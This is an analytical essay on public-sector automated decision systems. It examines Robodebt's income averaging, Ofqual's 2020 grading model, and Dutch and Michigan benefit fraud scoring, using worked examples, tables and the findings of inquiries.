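In 2017 New York City's council set up a task force on the city's use of automated decision systems, but its members could not agree on what the term covered. One city agency complained that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas. After 18 months, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems should be subject to oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2022).

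An effect-based trigger deals with the spreadsheet fairly well. It would cover a formula that works out a person's rent subsidy but not one that adds up office expenses, because only the first decides something about a member of the public. Systems that only contribute to a decision are harder to classify. The two New South Wales researchers disagreed about an online wills service that decides which documents a senior member of staff needs to examine. The first doubted that it directly influenced an administrative decision, since the staff member still made the decision, while the second thought that it did. An agency that wanted to avoid extra duties could describe many systems as mere assistance in the same way. A regulator would have to check what happens to the documents the software doesn't select. If no senior person reads them, the software has made the decision for those wills.

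## How Robodebt turned averaged income into false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid welfare benefits through a programme called Centrelink, ran Robodebt from 2015 to November 2019 to look for overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Under the scheme, a person who never received a letter could end up with a debt that no official had examined. The software was rule-based, and anyone could have done the calculation that caused most of the trouble by hand.

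### From a tax record to a debt

Centrelink based each fortnight's benefit on what the recipient reported earning in that fortnight, and paid less when earnings were higher. The Australian Taxation Office kept a coarser record, which showed what each employer had paid the person over a financial year or part of one.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations after investigating the scheme. Its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, explains how DHS turned a difference between the two records into a debt:

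1. Software compared the income that employers had declared to the tax office with the income that the person had reported to Centrelink.
2. If the two didn't match, DHS told the person to go online and explain the difference.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
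4. The software recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as if the averaged income were real, and DHS treated any excess payment as a debt.

People confirmed the employer's figure because it matched what they had earned over the year. This was an easy mistake to make, since DHS didn't warn them that it would then average the total.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of 2011–12, then lost the job and spent the other 13 on Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit, earning nothing. Their income for the year was A$13,000, which averaging spreads over 26 fortnights at A$500 each.

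At the time, a Newstart recipient could earn A$62 a fortnight without losing any benefit. Each dollar from A$62 to A$250 reduced the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$250 reduced it by 60 cents. An income of A$500 therefore had this effect:

reduction = 0.5 × (250 − 62) + 0.6 × (500 − 250) = 94 + 150 = A$244 a fortnight

| Fortnights | Actual income | Averaged income | Correct reduction in benefit | Reduction after averaging |
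|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13, in work | A$1,000 | A$500 | No benefit paid | No benefit paid |
| 14–26, on Newstart | A$0 | A$500 | A$0 | A$244 |

The false debt is 13 × A$244, or A$3,172. DHS could add a 10% penalty, for a total of about A$3,489. This person reported their income correctly every fortnight and owes nothing. The full payment for a single adult was then just under A$490 a fortnight, so DHS would be reclaiming about half the benefit even before the penalty.

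The error would not have occurred if the employer had given the dates of the job, because the software would have divided the A$13,000 among the 13 fortnights worked and assigned nothing to the rest. But employers didn't have to give a period more precise than the financial year.

Averaging could also understate a debt. Someone who received Newstart all year, earned A$500 in 13 of the fortnights and reported none of it would owe A$3,172. Averaging assigns A$250 to each of the 26 fortnights, which reduces the benefit by A$94 each time and gives a debt of A$2,444. False debts arose when averaging moved wages from fortnights when a person received no benefit into fortnights when they did. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, explained on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that the method was particularly unsuitable for students because the academic year and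 the tax year don't coincide.

### Debts, settlements and deaths

The government unlawfully claimed A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. According to Beach, it collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each.

Not all of these debts were false. When DHS recalculated some of them without averaging, it found that people owed at least as much as it had collected. The government had still acted unlawfully in those cases because it demanded the money without adequate evidence.

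Nobody knows exactly how many of the debts were false. In about 20% of the early online cases, DHS raised no debt after contact with the person, and critics called this the scheme's error rate. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, rejected that term in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) because a similar share of the older manual checks had also ended without a debt. His objection is fair, but the 20% also leaves out anyone who had a false debt and never replied.

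The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. Two months earlier, the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, had advised that parts of the process did not comply with social security law, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by the federal National Anti-Corruption Commission on six people involved in the scheme.

Later that November, the government consented to Federal Court orders in a case that Deanna Amato, a former benefit recipient, had brought over her debt. The court declared the demand invalid because averaged income could not establish that she owed the money. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, write that the court declared the scheme's debt notices invalid. But the orders concerned only Amato, and because the government consented, the court never heard a full argument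 about the scheme. The same reasoning nevertheless applied to every debt based on averaging alone.

In 2020 the government decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and to refund what it had collected. A class action for compensation continued, and in June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. Around 400,000 people received a share in late 2022. More than half got less than A$300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

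The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. The documents supported a more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two claimants sought to appeal against the first settlement in 2024, and the parties agreed on a second one in 2025. Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government must pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the original A$112 million:

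- A$475 million in compensation, from which the company that funded the appeal receives A$35 million
- up to A$13.5 million for legal costs
- up to A$60 million to administer the payments

About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). If the administrators paid out all the compensation, each person would receive about A$3,500 on average. Claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 if the government wrongly took money from them. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least what they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment instead. Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first individual payments in mid-2028, according to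 its web page *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The Royal Commission found that at least three known suicides resulted from the scheme and was confident there had been others, according to BBC's *Robodebt*. One of those who died, in January 2017, was Rhys Cauzzo, a 28-year-old whom DHS was pursuing for debts. The minister responsible, Alan Tudge, wrote to Cauzzo's mother that the department had handled the case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively", as AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports. The new settlement lets people claim if they developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them and a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

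In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it had investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had misled officials in the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy. He had told them in 2015 that the new system would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging would be central to it. The commission also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017, partly by leaving legal advice from 2014 out of the department's first response.

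The agency did not refer either of them for prosecution because their statements to its investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial, and it judged the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence. The agency found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister. A separate inquiry by a public service taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

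### Would a different algorithm have prevented the harm?

No law allowed DHS to treat averaged income as proof of a debt. The Social Security Act based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so that people got help when they were short of money. A more complex algorithm could have made better estimates, for example by learning from other workers' records which months were busy in a given trade, but they would still have been estimates. Payslips would have shown what people actually earned, and DHS could then have calculated the right benefit with simple arithmetic.

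Officials had heard about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at DSS advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, a briefing to ministers included DSS's view that the proposal needed a change in the law. The version that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how DHS assessed income. Later, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected averaging in many cases, but DHS kept using it.

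A more complex algorithm would probably have made those warnings less likely. DSS's lawyers could see the problem with averaging from a description of the method. With a neural network, they might have needed a specialist to identify its assumptions about people's pay. Murray and colleagues argue that the algorithm was so simple that its harms were "entirely predictable from the outset". Its simplicity helped people find the flaw, but officials still didn't act on it.

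The removal of human checks is more closely connected to the software. Before Robodebt, DHS found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the riskiest 20,000 or so. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide pay details. Under Robodebt, DHS stopped using its legal powers to get information from employers. The Royal Commission found no meaningful human intervention in calculating the online system's debts or notifying people of them. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's explanation that the automation could only follow fixed business rules.

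A better algorithm could have helped if DHS had used it to choose which files staff should open. A model trained on the results of past investigations might have picked out real overpayments more accurately than the old risk ratings. But staff would still have had to investigate each file, and the scheme's expected savings depended on doing most of that work without them.

Having staff carry out each step would not have been enough to protect people either. From July 2015, a year before the first online cases, DHS staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. If someone didn't respond, staff used the tax office's figure to raise a debt. An official following those instructions could have produced the A$3,172 debt in the example, just as the software could. The old checks protected people because staff looked for further evidence, and that protection ended when DHS stopped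 asking employers for it.

DHS also reversed the burden of proof by presuming that people owed a debt unless they could show otherwise. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a Senate committee report, describes DHS as having largely outsourced the checking to benefit recipients. They had to account for income from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their former employers had gone out of business.

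Many people didn't know they had anything to disprove. DHS wrote to the addresses it had on file, which were often years old, and only about 40% of people made contact during the 2015 pilots. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. No algorithm, simple or complex, would have fixed an old address or found a lost payslip. A complex one might have made a debt harder to dispute, because people would have had more trouble tracing the figure. But even though averaging is simple, Glenn found that many people who complained had not realised DHS would average their income.

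The choice of calculation had more effect on whom the scheme hurt. Averaging is most likely to go wrong when earnings vary, and many casual workers and people who move in and out of work claim benefits. A more sophisticated program might have recognised irregular work and sent those cases to staff, but DHS could have done much the same by adding one rule to refer any case where the person had received a benefit for only part of the period.

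Poverty and illness made a false debt much harder to deal with. Many recipients could not use an online system or had no access to one. DHS had planned for staff to help people it identified as vulnerable, but Glenn recommended including more people in that group. A different calculation would have changed how many ill people received a false debt, but it would not have made the letter easier for them to answer.

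DHS collected true and false debts in the same way. It deducted money from current benefits, took tax refunds and used private debt collectors when people didn't respond. The Royal Commission later recommended that the government generally suspend recovery while a person disputes a debt. That safeguard would have worked whatever kind of algorithm produced the debt, but only for people who knew they could object.

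Some false debts came from ordinary software faults. The online system sometimes deleted income that a person had already declared. It could also count the same wages twice if the employer's name differed between the two records. DHS launched the system without testing the screens on users, which it planned to do the following year. Better testing would probably have caught many of these faults. A more complex program would have needed even more testing.

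Testing whether the software followed its rules would not have revealed the main problem. Glenn examined those rules and concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate given the information DHS had at the time. In the example, that information is an annual total of A$13,000, which the software would have averaged correctly. By then DSS had given his office the 2014 legal advice, but had misleadingly said it concerned a different proposal. DHS had paused the scheme in January to fix some of its problems, and resumed it after his report.

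### How much automation contributed

According to Bushell-Embling, Van den Hengel described Robodebt as human decision-making applied at scale. That description leaves open how much of the scale came from the software, but Glenn's figures allow a rough estimate.

| Period | How DHS handled the cases | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Staff investigated and could ask employers for details | About 20,000 a year |
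| From July 2015 | Staff applied the new approach by hand | 100,000 |
| 2016–17 (planned) | Mostly through the online system | About 783,000 |

DHS ran the new approach manually for about a year before it had the online system, and in that time it dealt with roughly five times as many cases as before. Extra staff may explain some of that increase, but DHS also saved time by investigating less. The online system was then supposed to handle nearly eight times as many again.

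DHS could hardly have reached that number without automation, although the method was already producing debts before it was automated. If a full manual investigation took five hours, 783,000 investigations would take about 3.9 million hours, or a year's work for some 2,200 full-time staff. The department had left most discrepancies alone for years because it lacked the resources to investigate them.

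The scheme grew because simple software did work that staff had once done. DHS needed to match two sets of records, send standard letters, run a website and divide one number by another. A computer can do that division for 800,000 people almost as easily as for one, and machine learning would not have let DHS handle many more cases.

Averaging is harder to dismiss as incidental, because it gave DHS an income figure for every fortnight, including those it knew nothing about. Without such a figure, an unanswered letter would have left a case open for someone to investigate. A neural network could also have estimated the missing incomes, possibly with fewer mistakes. Suppose that 100,000 people with a discrepancy owed nothing, and that averaging would produce debts for 70,000 of them and a neural network for 20,000. The network would produce 50,000 fewer false debts, so the choice of technique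 could have made a large difference.

The other 20,000 would still have received a demand that DHS had no evidence for, and they might have found it harder to fight. A tribunal could reject averaging itself, because the method assumes that a person earned the same amount every fortnight. The tribunal might have been slower to reject a model that was usually right, and DHS would have had more reason to defend the model's mistakes.

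## The 2020 exam grades in England

The pandemic stopped England's summer exams in 2020, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, had no way to find out how pupils would have done in them. Robodebt's officials, by contrast, could have asked employers for the real figures. Ofqual's grading model took more steps than Robodebt's single division, but its central formula fits on one line. Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August, and the government and Ofqual withdrew the model's grades on 17 August.

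A levels are the exams that most university applicants in England take at 18. The grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. About 275,000 pupils were waiting for 718,000 A-level grades that summer, and another 951,000 were waiting for grades in GCSEs, which pupils take at 16.

### What the government asked for

Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, considered postponing the exams but decided that a delay would also disrupt the next school year, and that pupils needed results to move on to university or work. In *Direction under S 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act*, Williamson (2020) told Ofqual to have grades calculated from schools' judgements and other evidence, using one method for every school. He also wanted Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Pupils could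 appeal if someone had used the wrong data or applied the method wrongly, but they could not appeal against a teacher's judgement of their ability. Those who thought they deserved better could sit an exam once schools reopened.

Schools submitted a grade for each pupil in each subject and a ranking of the pupils. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a technical report of more than 300 pages, explains why Ofqual wanted both. In earlier research, teachers had predicted about half of grades correctly, a third too high and a sixth too low. They were better at ranking pupils. A teacher who overestimates every pupil by one grade can still rank them correctly.

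The grades teachers gave in 2020 were high, with 37.7% at A or A*, compared with 25.2% of actual results in 2019. That share had changed by only about one percentage point between 2018 and 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had based grades on how pupils would do on a good day.

### From a school's past to a pupil's grade

Ofqual compared 11 models and chose one that predicted well, showed little connection between its errors and the kinds of pupils a school had, and was fairly easy to explain to schools. It first predicts how many pupils at a school will get each grade in a subject, and only then decides which pupils get them. For any one school, subject and grade, the prediction is:

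*P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

- *P* is the share of this year's pupils who should get that grade or better.
- *c* is the share of the school's past pupils who did. For A levels, the past means the previous three years.
- *q* is the share who would get it if this year's pupils did as well as pupils across the country with similar earlier results. For A levels, these are GCSE results.
- *p* is the same national estimate for the school's past pupils.
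- *r* is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results the exam boards could find, either this year or in the past, whichever is lower.

The difference *q* − *p* raises the prediction if this year's pupils did better in their earlier exams than past pupils had. If the boards have no earlier results, *r* is zero and the school gets its old distribution.

The exam boards then assigned the predicted grades in order of the teachers' ranking, starting from the top. Finally, they adjusted the grade boundaries across the country to bring the totals close to a national prediction. In all but small groups, the boards used each pupil's place in the ranking but not the grade the teacher had given.

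### A school's first outstanding pupil

Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for an A-level subject, and none of its 60 pupils in the past three years got an A*. This year's class is like the earlier ones, except that a pupil with GCSE results in the top tenth nationally takes the place of one near the middle. The teachers rank this pupil first and give them an A*.

In a table that Ofqual uses as an illustration, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth get an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth tenth from the top. Replacing one pupil in 20 therefore raises the prediction for A* by (36.1 − 0.5) ÷ 20, or about 1.8 percentage points. If the boards have everyone's GCSE results, *r* is 1, and the class's grades come out as follows:

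| Grade or better | Past pupils (*c*) | Adjustment (*q* − *p*) | Prediction (*P*) | Pupils out of 20 | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | 0.4 | 0 |
| A | 10% | +3.6 | 13.6% | 2.7 | 3 |
| B | 30% | +3.4 | 33.4% | 6.7 | 7 |

The outstanding pupil gets an A rather than an A*. This pupil's excellent GCSEs instead help the classmate ranked third, who gets an A because the adjustment for GCSE results raises the school's number of As from two to three. The national adjustment might still lift the outstanding pupil to an A*. Before that adjustment, A* started at 600 on the boards' scale, and this pupil would have about 594. Whether the national adjustment closed the gap would depend on pupils at other schools.

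The same arithmetic applies at the bottom of the class. If three of the 60 past pupils had failed, the pupil ranked last this year would fail, even if the teachers expected everyone to pass.

### The exemption for small groups

The past results of a handful of pupils are a poor guide to the next handful, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades in small groups. It measured the size of a group with a type of average, the harmonic mean, that stays low if either the current class or the past record is small:

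size = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ pupils this year + 0.5 ÷ past pupils)

Pupils in groups below a size of 5 received their teachers' grades. For groups above 15, the model alone determined the grade distribution. For groups in between, the boards blended the teachers' distribution with the model's, giving the teachers' more weight in smaller groups. A school with no past results in the subject also kept its teachers' grades.

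The class of 20 has a calculated size of 30, so its teachers' grades don't count. If the same pupil were in a class of six, at a school where none of 18 past pupils got an A*, the calculated size would be 9 and the teachers' grades would get 60% of the weight. The teachers gave one of the six pupils an A*, or 16.7%, and the model predicts 5.9%. The weighted average is 12.4%, or 0.7 of a pupil, which rounds up to one, so the pupil gets an A* that they would not have got in the larger class.

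Because teachers' grades were generous, this exemption was bound to raise results in small groups. Ofqual considered offsetting the increase by lowering grades elsewhere, but decided that this would punish pupils in large classes for generosity they hadn't benefited from. Those pupils still ended up worse off relative to pupils in small groups.

### Whose grades fell

The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but around 25,000 fell by two or more. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but one grade can decide whether an applicant gets into a university.

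Overall, results still rose slightly, with A and A* grades making up 27.6% of the total, up 2.4 percentage points from 2019. The increase varied a good deal by type of school.

| Type of school | A or A* in 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (model) | Change from 2019, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 24.9% | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
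| Selective state | 37.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 21.6% | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Independent schools, which charge fees, gained more than twice as many percentage points as comprehensives, which are state schools that don't select pupils by ability. But independent schools started from a much higher level. Relative to their 2019 results, they gained 11% and comprehensives gained 10%. The colleges gained least on both measures, with a relative gain of about 1.5%, and ended below their 2018 level.

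The exemption for small groups probably explains much of this, since independent schools tend to have small classes and colleges large ones. Results by subject show the same pattern. In music, where 69% of schools had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, the share of top grades rose by 16.5 points. In maths, where 9% did, it rose by 0.8 points. A reasonable statistical precaution was enough to favour fee-paying schools, without anyone having to design that preference into the model.

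### Ofqual's defence

Ofqual had good reasons to adjust the teachers' grades. Schools had no common standard and had used different methods, so a pupil with a strict teacher could have lost a university place to one with a generous teacher. Ofqual describes fairness between pupils at different schools as the key purpose of the adjustment, ahead of keeping grades down nationally. The model also held national standards fairly steady, as Williamson had asked.

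Ofqual had also tested the model by using data from earlier years to predict 2019 grades and comparing the predictions with the real grades. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries. For GCSEs this was true of only 12 of 22 subjects, although English and maths reached 99%. It also compared how often the model predicted the exact grade with how often ordinary examiners give the grade a senior examiner would have given, and found the ranges similar.

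These tests probably overstate the model's accuracy, because there were no teachers' rankings for 2019. Ofqual used the order of pupils' actual exam marks instead, in effect assuming that teachers would rank everyone perfectly. A margin of one grade either way is also wide, since for a pupil who deserved a B it covers everything from A to C.

The comparison with marking is a better argument, because exams misjudge some pupils too. But a pupil who suspects a marking error can ask someone to check the script. In 2020 there was no script to check, and the appeal rules didn't let pupils argue that they were better than their school's record. The model's errors also fall most heavily on pupils who differ from earlier pupils at their school.

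Ofqual also looked for bias against particular groups. It measured the gaps in grades between groups, such as boys and girls, ethnic groups, and richer and poorer areas, after allowing for earlier results. It then compared these gaps with those in 2018 and 2019. In A-level maths, boys did better than girls with similar GCSEs by 0.34 of a grade in 2020, compared with 0.51 in 2019 and 0.35 in 2018. The other changes were mostly small, and Ofqual concluded there was no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

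That is useful evidence against one kind of unfairness, since a badly designed model could have widened those gaps and this one generally didn't. But a model built to reproduce schools' past results will also tend to reproduce past gaps, so a large change would have been surprising.

A check on groups can also miss serious unfairness to individuals. Suppose 100 schools like the one in the example have 2,000 pupils between them, ten of whom would have earned an A* in an exam. If the model gives no A*s at these schools, it is right about whether a pupil deserves one in 1,990 cases, or 99.5%, but wrong about all ten who do. If those ten include boys and girls, rich and poor, in the usual proportions, comparing groups will barely reveal the errors.

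Someone who plans university places for the whole country can reasonably care most about the 99.5%. But a pupil can object that the grade is supposed to describe their own work, and nothing the outstanding pupil did could have changed how former pupils performed. Ofqual wrote that "we will never know" whether pupils would have done better in real exams. That is true, but the certificate would have shown the estimate as an ordinary grade.

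Teachers' grades could also be unfair to individuals, and nobody could test how accurate they were in 2020. But each grade was a judgement about that particular pupil, and teachers could allow for exceptional ones.

### What replaced the model

Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that, after the withdrawal, each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. This rule reversed the model's downgrades without lowering any grade already issued.

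It also brought back the problem the model was meant to solve. The teachers' grades included about 72,500 more As and A*s than the model had awarded, and the rule kept all of them. Pupils with strict teachers now competed with many more pupils who had lenient ones. An A from 2020 was also less informative to a university or employer than an A from 2019. Universities had already begun to fill places using the first set of grades, and then had to deal with applicants who now met their offers.

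The government didn't try a similar model the following year. Under the Department for Education's *Direction issued to Ofqual* (2021), teachers would assess pupils on a range of evidence. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, warned in *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models to award* that public bodies had become less willing to use statistical models because they feared a backlash. Some caution was justified, but an agency that gives up a sound model will not necessarily replace it with something fairer.

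### Why the correction took only days

Robodebt ran for more than four years on an even simpler calculation than the one behind the exam grades. The grades, though, look like good evidence that simple systems are easy to see through and so may need less oversight than complex ones. People understood the basic objection, that a school's past results limited the grades its pupils could get, without following the formula.

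But simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because the simpler of the two schemes lasted much longer. The exam model also wasn't simple by every standard. Before the A-level results came out, the Office for Statistics Regulation called the models used across the UK "complex".

Ofqual consulted on its plans in the spring, said in May how many years of results it would use, and published the full method with the A-level results, so outside statisticians could check it at once. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked for a review on 14 August, one day after the results. The society later wrote in *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models* that regulators had abandoned the models because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results.

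The way pupils learned of their grades may have mattered more than the publication of the formula. Robodebt's averaging was public too, and the scheme continued after the Ombudsman's report described it. But the pupils all got their grades on the same morning, and schools had a second grade for each pupil to compare with the first. People who received a Robodebt letter usually dealt with it alone and had no correct figure to compare with the false one.

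The effect of the standing of the people involved is harder to assess. The exam pupils came from all kinds of families and had parents, teachers and head teachers to speak for them. Robodebt targeted people on benefits whom the government accused of taking too much. This probably made a difference, but the two cases don't show how much.

Reversing the grades was also far easier than ending Robodebt, which required the Australian government to give up savings it had counted on. The exam boards already held a teacher's grade for every pupil, so they could replace the results within days. Ministers couldn't wait because the university term was approaching. Scotland had dropped its own model's results a week earlier, which made England's harder to defend.

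The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive, but they do count against relying on simplicity alone. A readable formula helps people who are already looking for a fault, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for looking. The Office for Statistics Regulation had said that regulating how public bodies use models was not its role. It agreed to a review after the Royal Statistical Society requested one, but its *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models designed for awarding 2020* (2020) excludes the effects on individual pupils' results. No compute threshold would have led anyone to examine those effects beforehand.

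If Ofqual had used a neural network, pupils would still have seen on 13 August that their grades were lower than those their teachers had given them. Statisticians would have needed longer to explain why, but ministers would have faced the same pupils and university deadline, with the same replacement grades available.

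## Benefit fraud scoring, from hand-written rules to machine learning

Agencies have looked for benefit fraud with tools ranging from a points system with three inputs to a machine learning model with 315. Comparing these tools comes closer to an experiment on model complexity than studying Robodebt or the 2020 exam grades, because nobody can rerun those two with a more complex model to see whether people would have fared better.

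### How a fraud score works

A fraud score is calculated from facts an agency holds about each claimant, such as age or address. As with a credit score, a formula combines these facts into one number, using weights that officials choose or software learns from past investigations. The agency then picks a cut-off and flags everyone who scores above it. A flag usually leads to an investigation, which may involve a request for bank statements or an unannounced home visit. The last step is the sanction, such as a repayment demand or a fine.

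Even a fairly accurate score flags many honest people, because most claimants are honest. Suppose 2% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and a score flags 80% of them along with 10% of the honest claimants. It flags 1,600 people correctly and 9,800 wrongly, so about 86% of the flags are wrong. An agency may still find the score useful, since checking 11,400 people at random would uncover only about 228 cases of fraud.

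The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of claimants who break the rules. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) reports that when the Dutch student finance agency chose students at random, 0.54% of its checks ended in the loss of a grant. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that random checks of welfare recipients in Rotterdam found some breach of the rules in about 21% of cases. The table applies the same score to three base rates.

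| Share who break the rules | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54% | 432 | 9,946 | 4% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 9,800 | 14% |
| 21% | 16,800 | 7,900 | 68% |

The number of honest people harmed also depends on what the agency does after flagging someone. At the 2% rate, an agency that sent a repayment demand to everyone it flagged would send one to 9,800 honest people. If staff investigated first and wrongly accused 5% of the honest people they looked at, 490 would get one. A better score that wrongly flagged half as many people would still lead to 4,900 false demands if nobody investigated, ten times as many as the worse score followed by investigation. The 5% is invented, and careless investigators could wrongly accuse a much larger share.

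### A points system for Dutch students

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023 it used age, distance from the parents' home and type of education to estimate who might be lying about their address. DUO assigned points based on age and distance together, then multiplied them by 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university.

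A score of 60 or more counted as high risk, so a student whose age and distance gave 70 points would be high risk on a basic vocational course (84 in total) but not at a university (56). Amnesty International found that the designers had relied on their "experiences" and "common sense", and that DUO never evaluated the result. Amnesty considers it unclear whether the EU's AI Act would cover such an algorithm.

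The inputs did not include a student's origin, but two of them were proxies for it. Students in vocational education, and those living near their parents, were more likely to have a non-European migration background. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, used software to sort 214,599 students from 2014 into three groups without data on origin.

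| Group | Students | Rated high-risk by DUO | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The software looked for groups that DUO's score treated differently, so the contrast in the third column is partly a result of how the groups were formed. The last column is better evidence of discrimination, because it comes from national statistics that were not used to form the groups. In May 2024, after seeing those statistics, the education minister told parliament that the bias seemed "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

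DUO scored more than 350,000 students, but no one lost a grant because of a high score alone. Staff chose whom to investigate, mostly from the higher risk categories, and contractors made about 24,000 home visits between 2012 and 2022. Since 2011 the law had required DUO to show only that it was "plausible" that a student lived elsewhere. Contractors visited one vocational student, Maureen, five days before she left for an internship in Curaçao. She was staying with her mother and had packed most of her things. Without asking her, DUO concluded from the nearly empty room that she didn't live there, and she had to repay €3,500.

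Students typically had to repay about €2,000 for each year, plus a fine of up to half that amount for a first offence. Journalists counted almost 10,000 accusations over a decade. More than 6,000 students objected, and one in five of them succeeded. This is a minimum estimate of the errors, because DUO needed little evidence for a finding and the burden of disproving it fell on the student.

The ministry estimates that checks based on the profile were about ten times as effective as random ones. If so, the profile's three crude inputs did help identify abuse. But when DUO switched to random checks in 2023, it also began to let students submit evidence after a visit, so it may have found less abuse partly because fewer of its findings were wrong. The government apologised in March 2024 and later announced that it would reverse the decisions based on the profile, at a cost of €61 million.

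### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency started using a system called MiDAS in October 2013, the year after it laid off 400 staff, a third of its workforce. The rules that lawyers later described were simple. According to Bridge Magazine, a Michigan news outlet, any disagreement between a worker and an employer about pay, dates or the reason for leaving could lead to a finding of fraud. One form asked claimants why they thought they were entitled to benefits, and a lawyer for some of them said the system automatically treated anyone who ticked "I needed the money" as a fraud.

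MiDAS also spread earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407 in early 2014 before his employer laid him off. Spread over 13 weeks, that is about $724 a week, even for the weeks when he earned nothing and received benefits.

DUO's software only suggested whom to investigate, but MiDAS could decide on its own that a claimant had committed fraud. The claimant then owed the benefits they had received, a penalty of four times that amount, and interest. Someone who had received $10,000 would get a bill for at least $50,000. *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by the law professor Kohl, describes how the agency sent notices to out-of-date addresses and treated its decisions as final after 30 days, even if the claimant had never seen them. It could then take money from wages and tax refunds. The number of fraud cases rose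 from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014.

Accounts of MiDAS usually give its error rate as 93%. That figure comes from an early review of only some of the 53,633 cases flagged by then, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A later, fuller review covered 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases that an investigator had handled.

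| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer opened the case | 22,589 | 44% |

The combined figure is about 70%. The agency may have sent investigators the cases with stronger evidence, so their involvement may not explain the whole difference. Their record was also poor, with more than two in five of their findings reversed.

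In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The agency could reasonably have asked for that money back. With the penalty, however, someone who had received $1,000 through an honest mistake owed $5,000 before interest.

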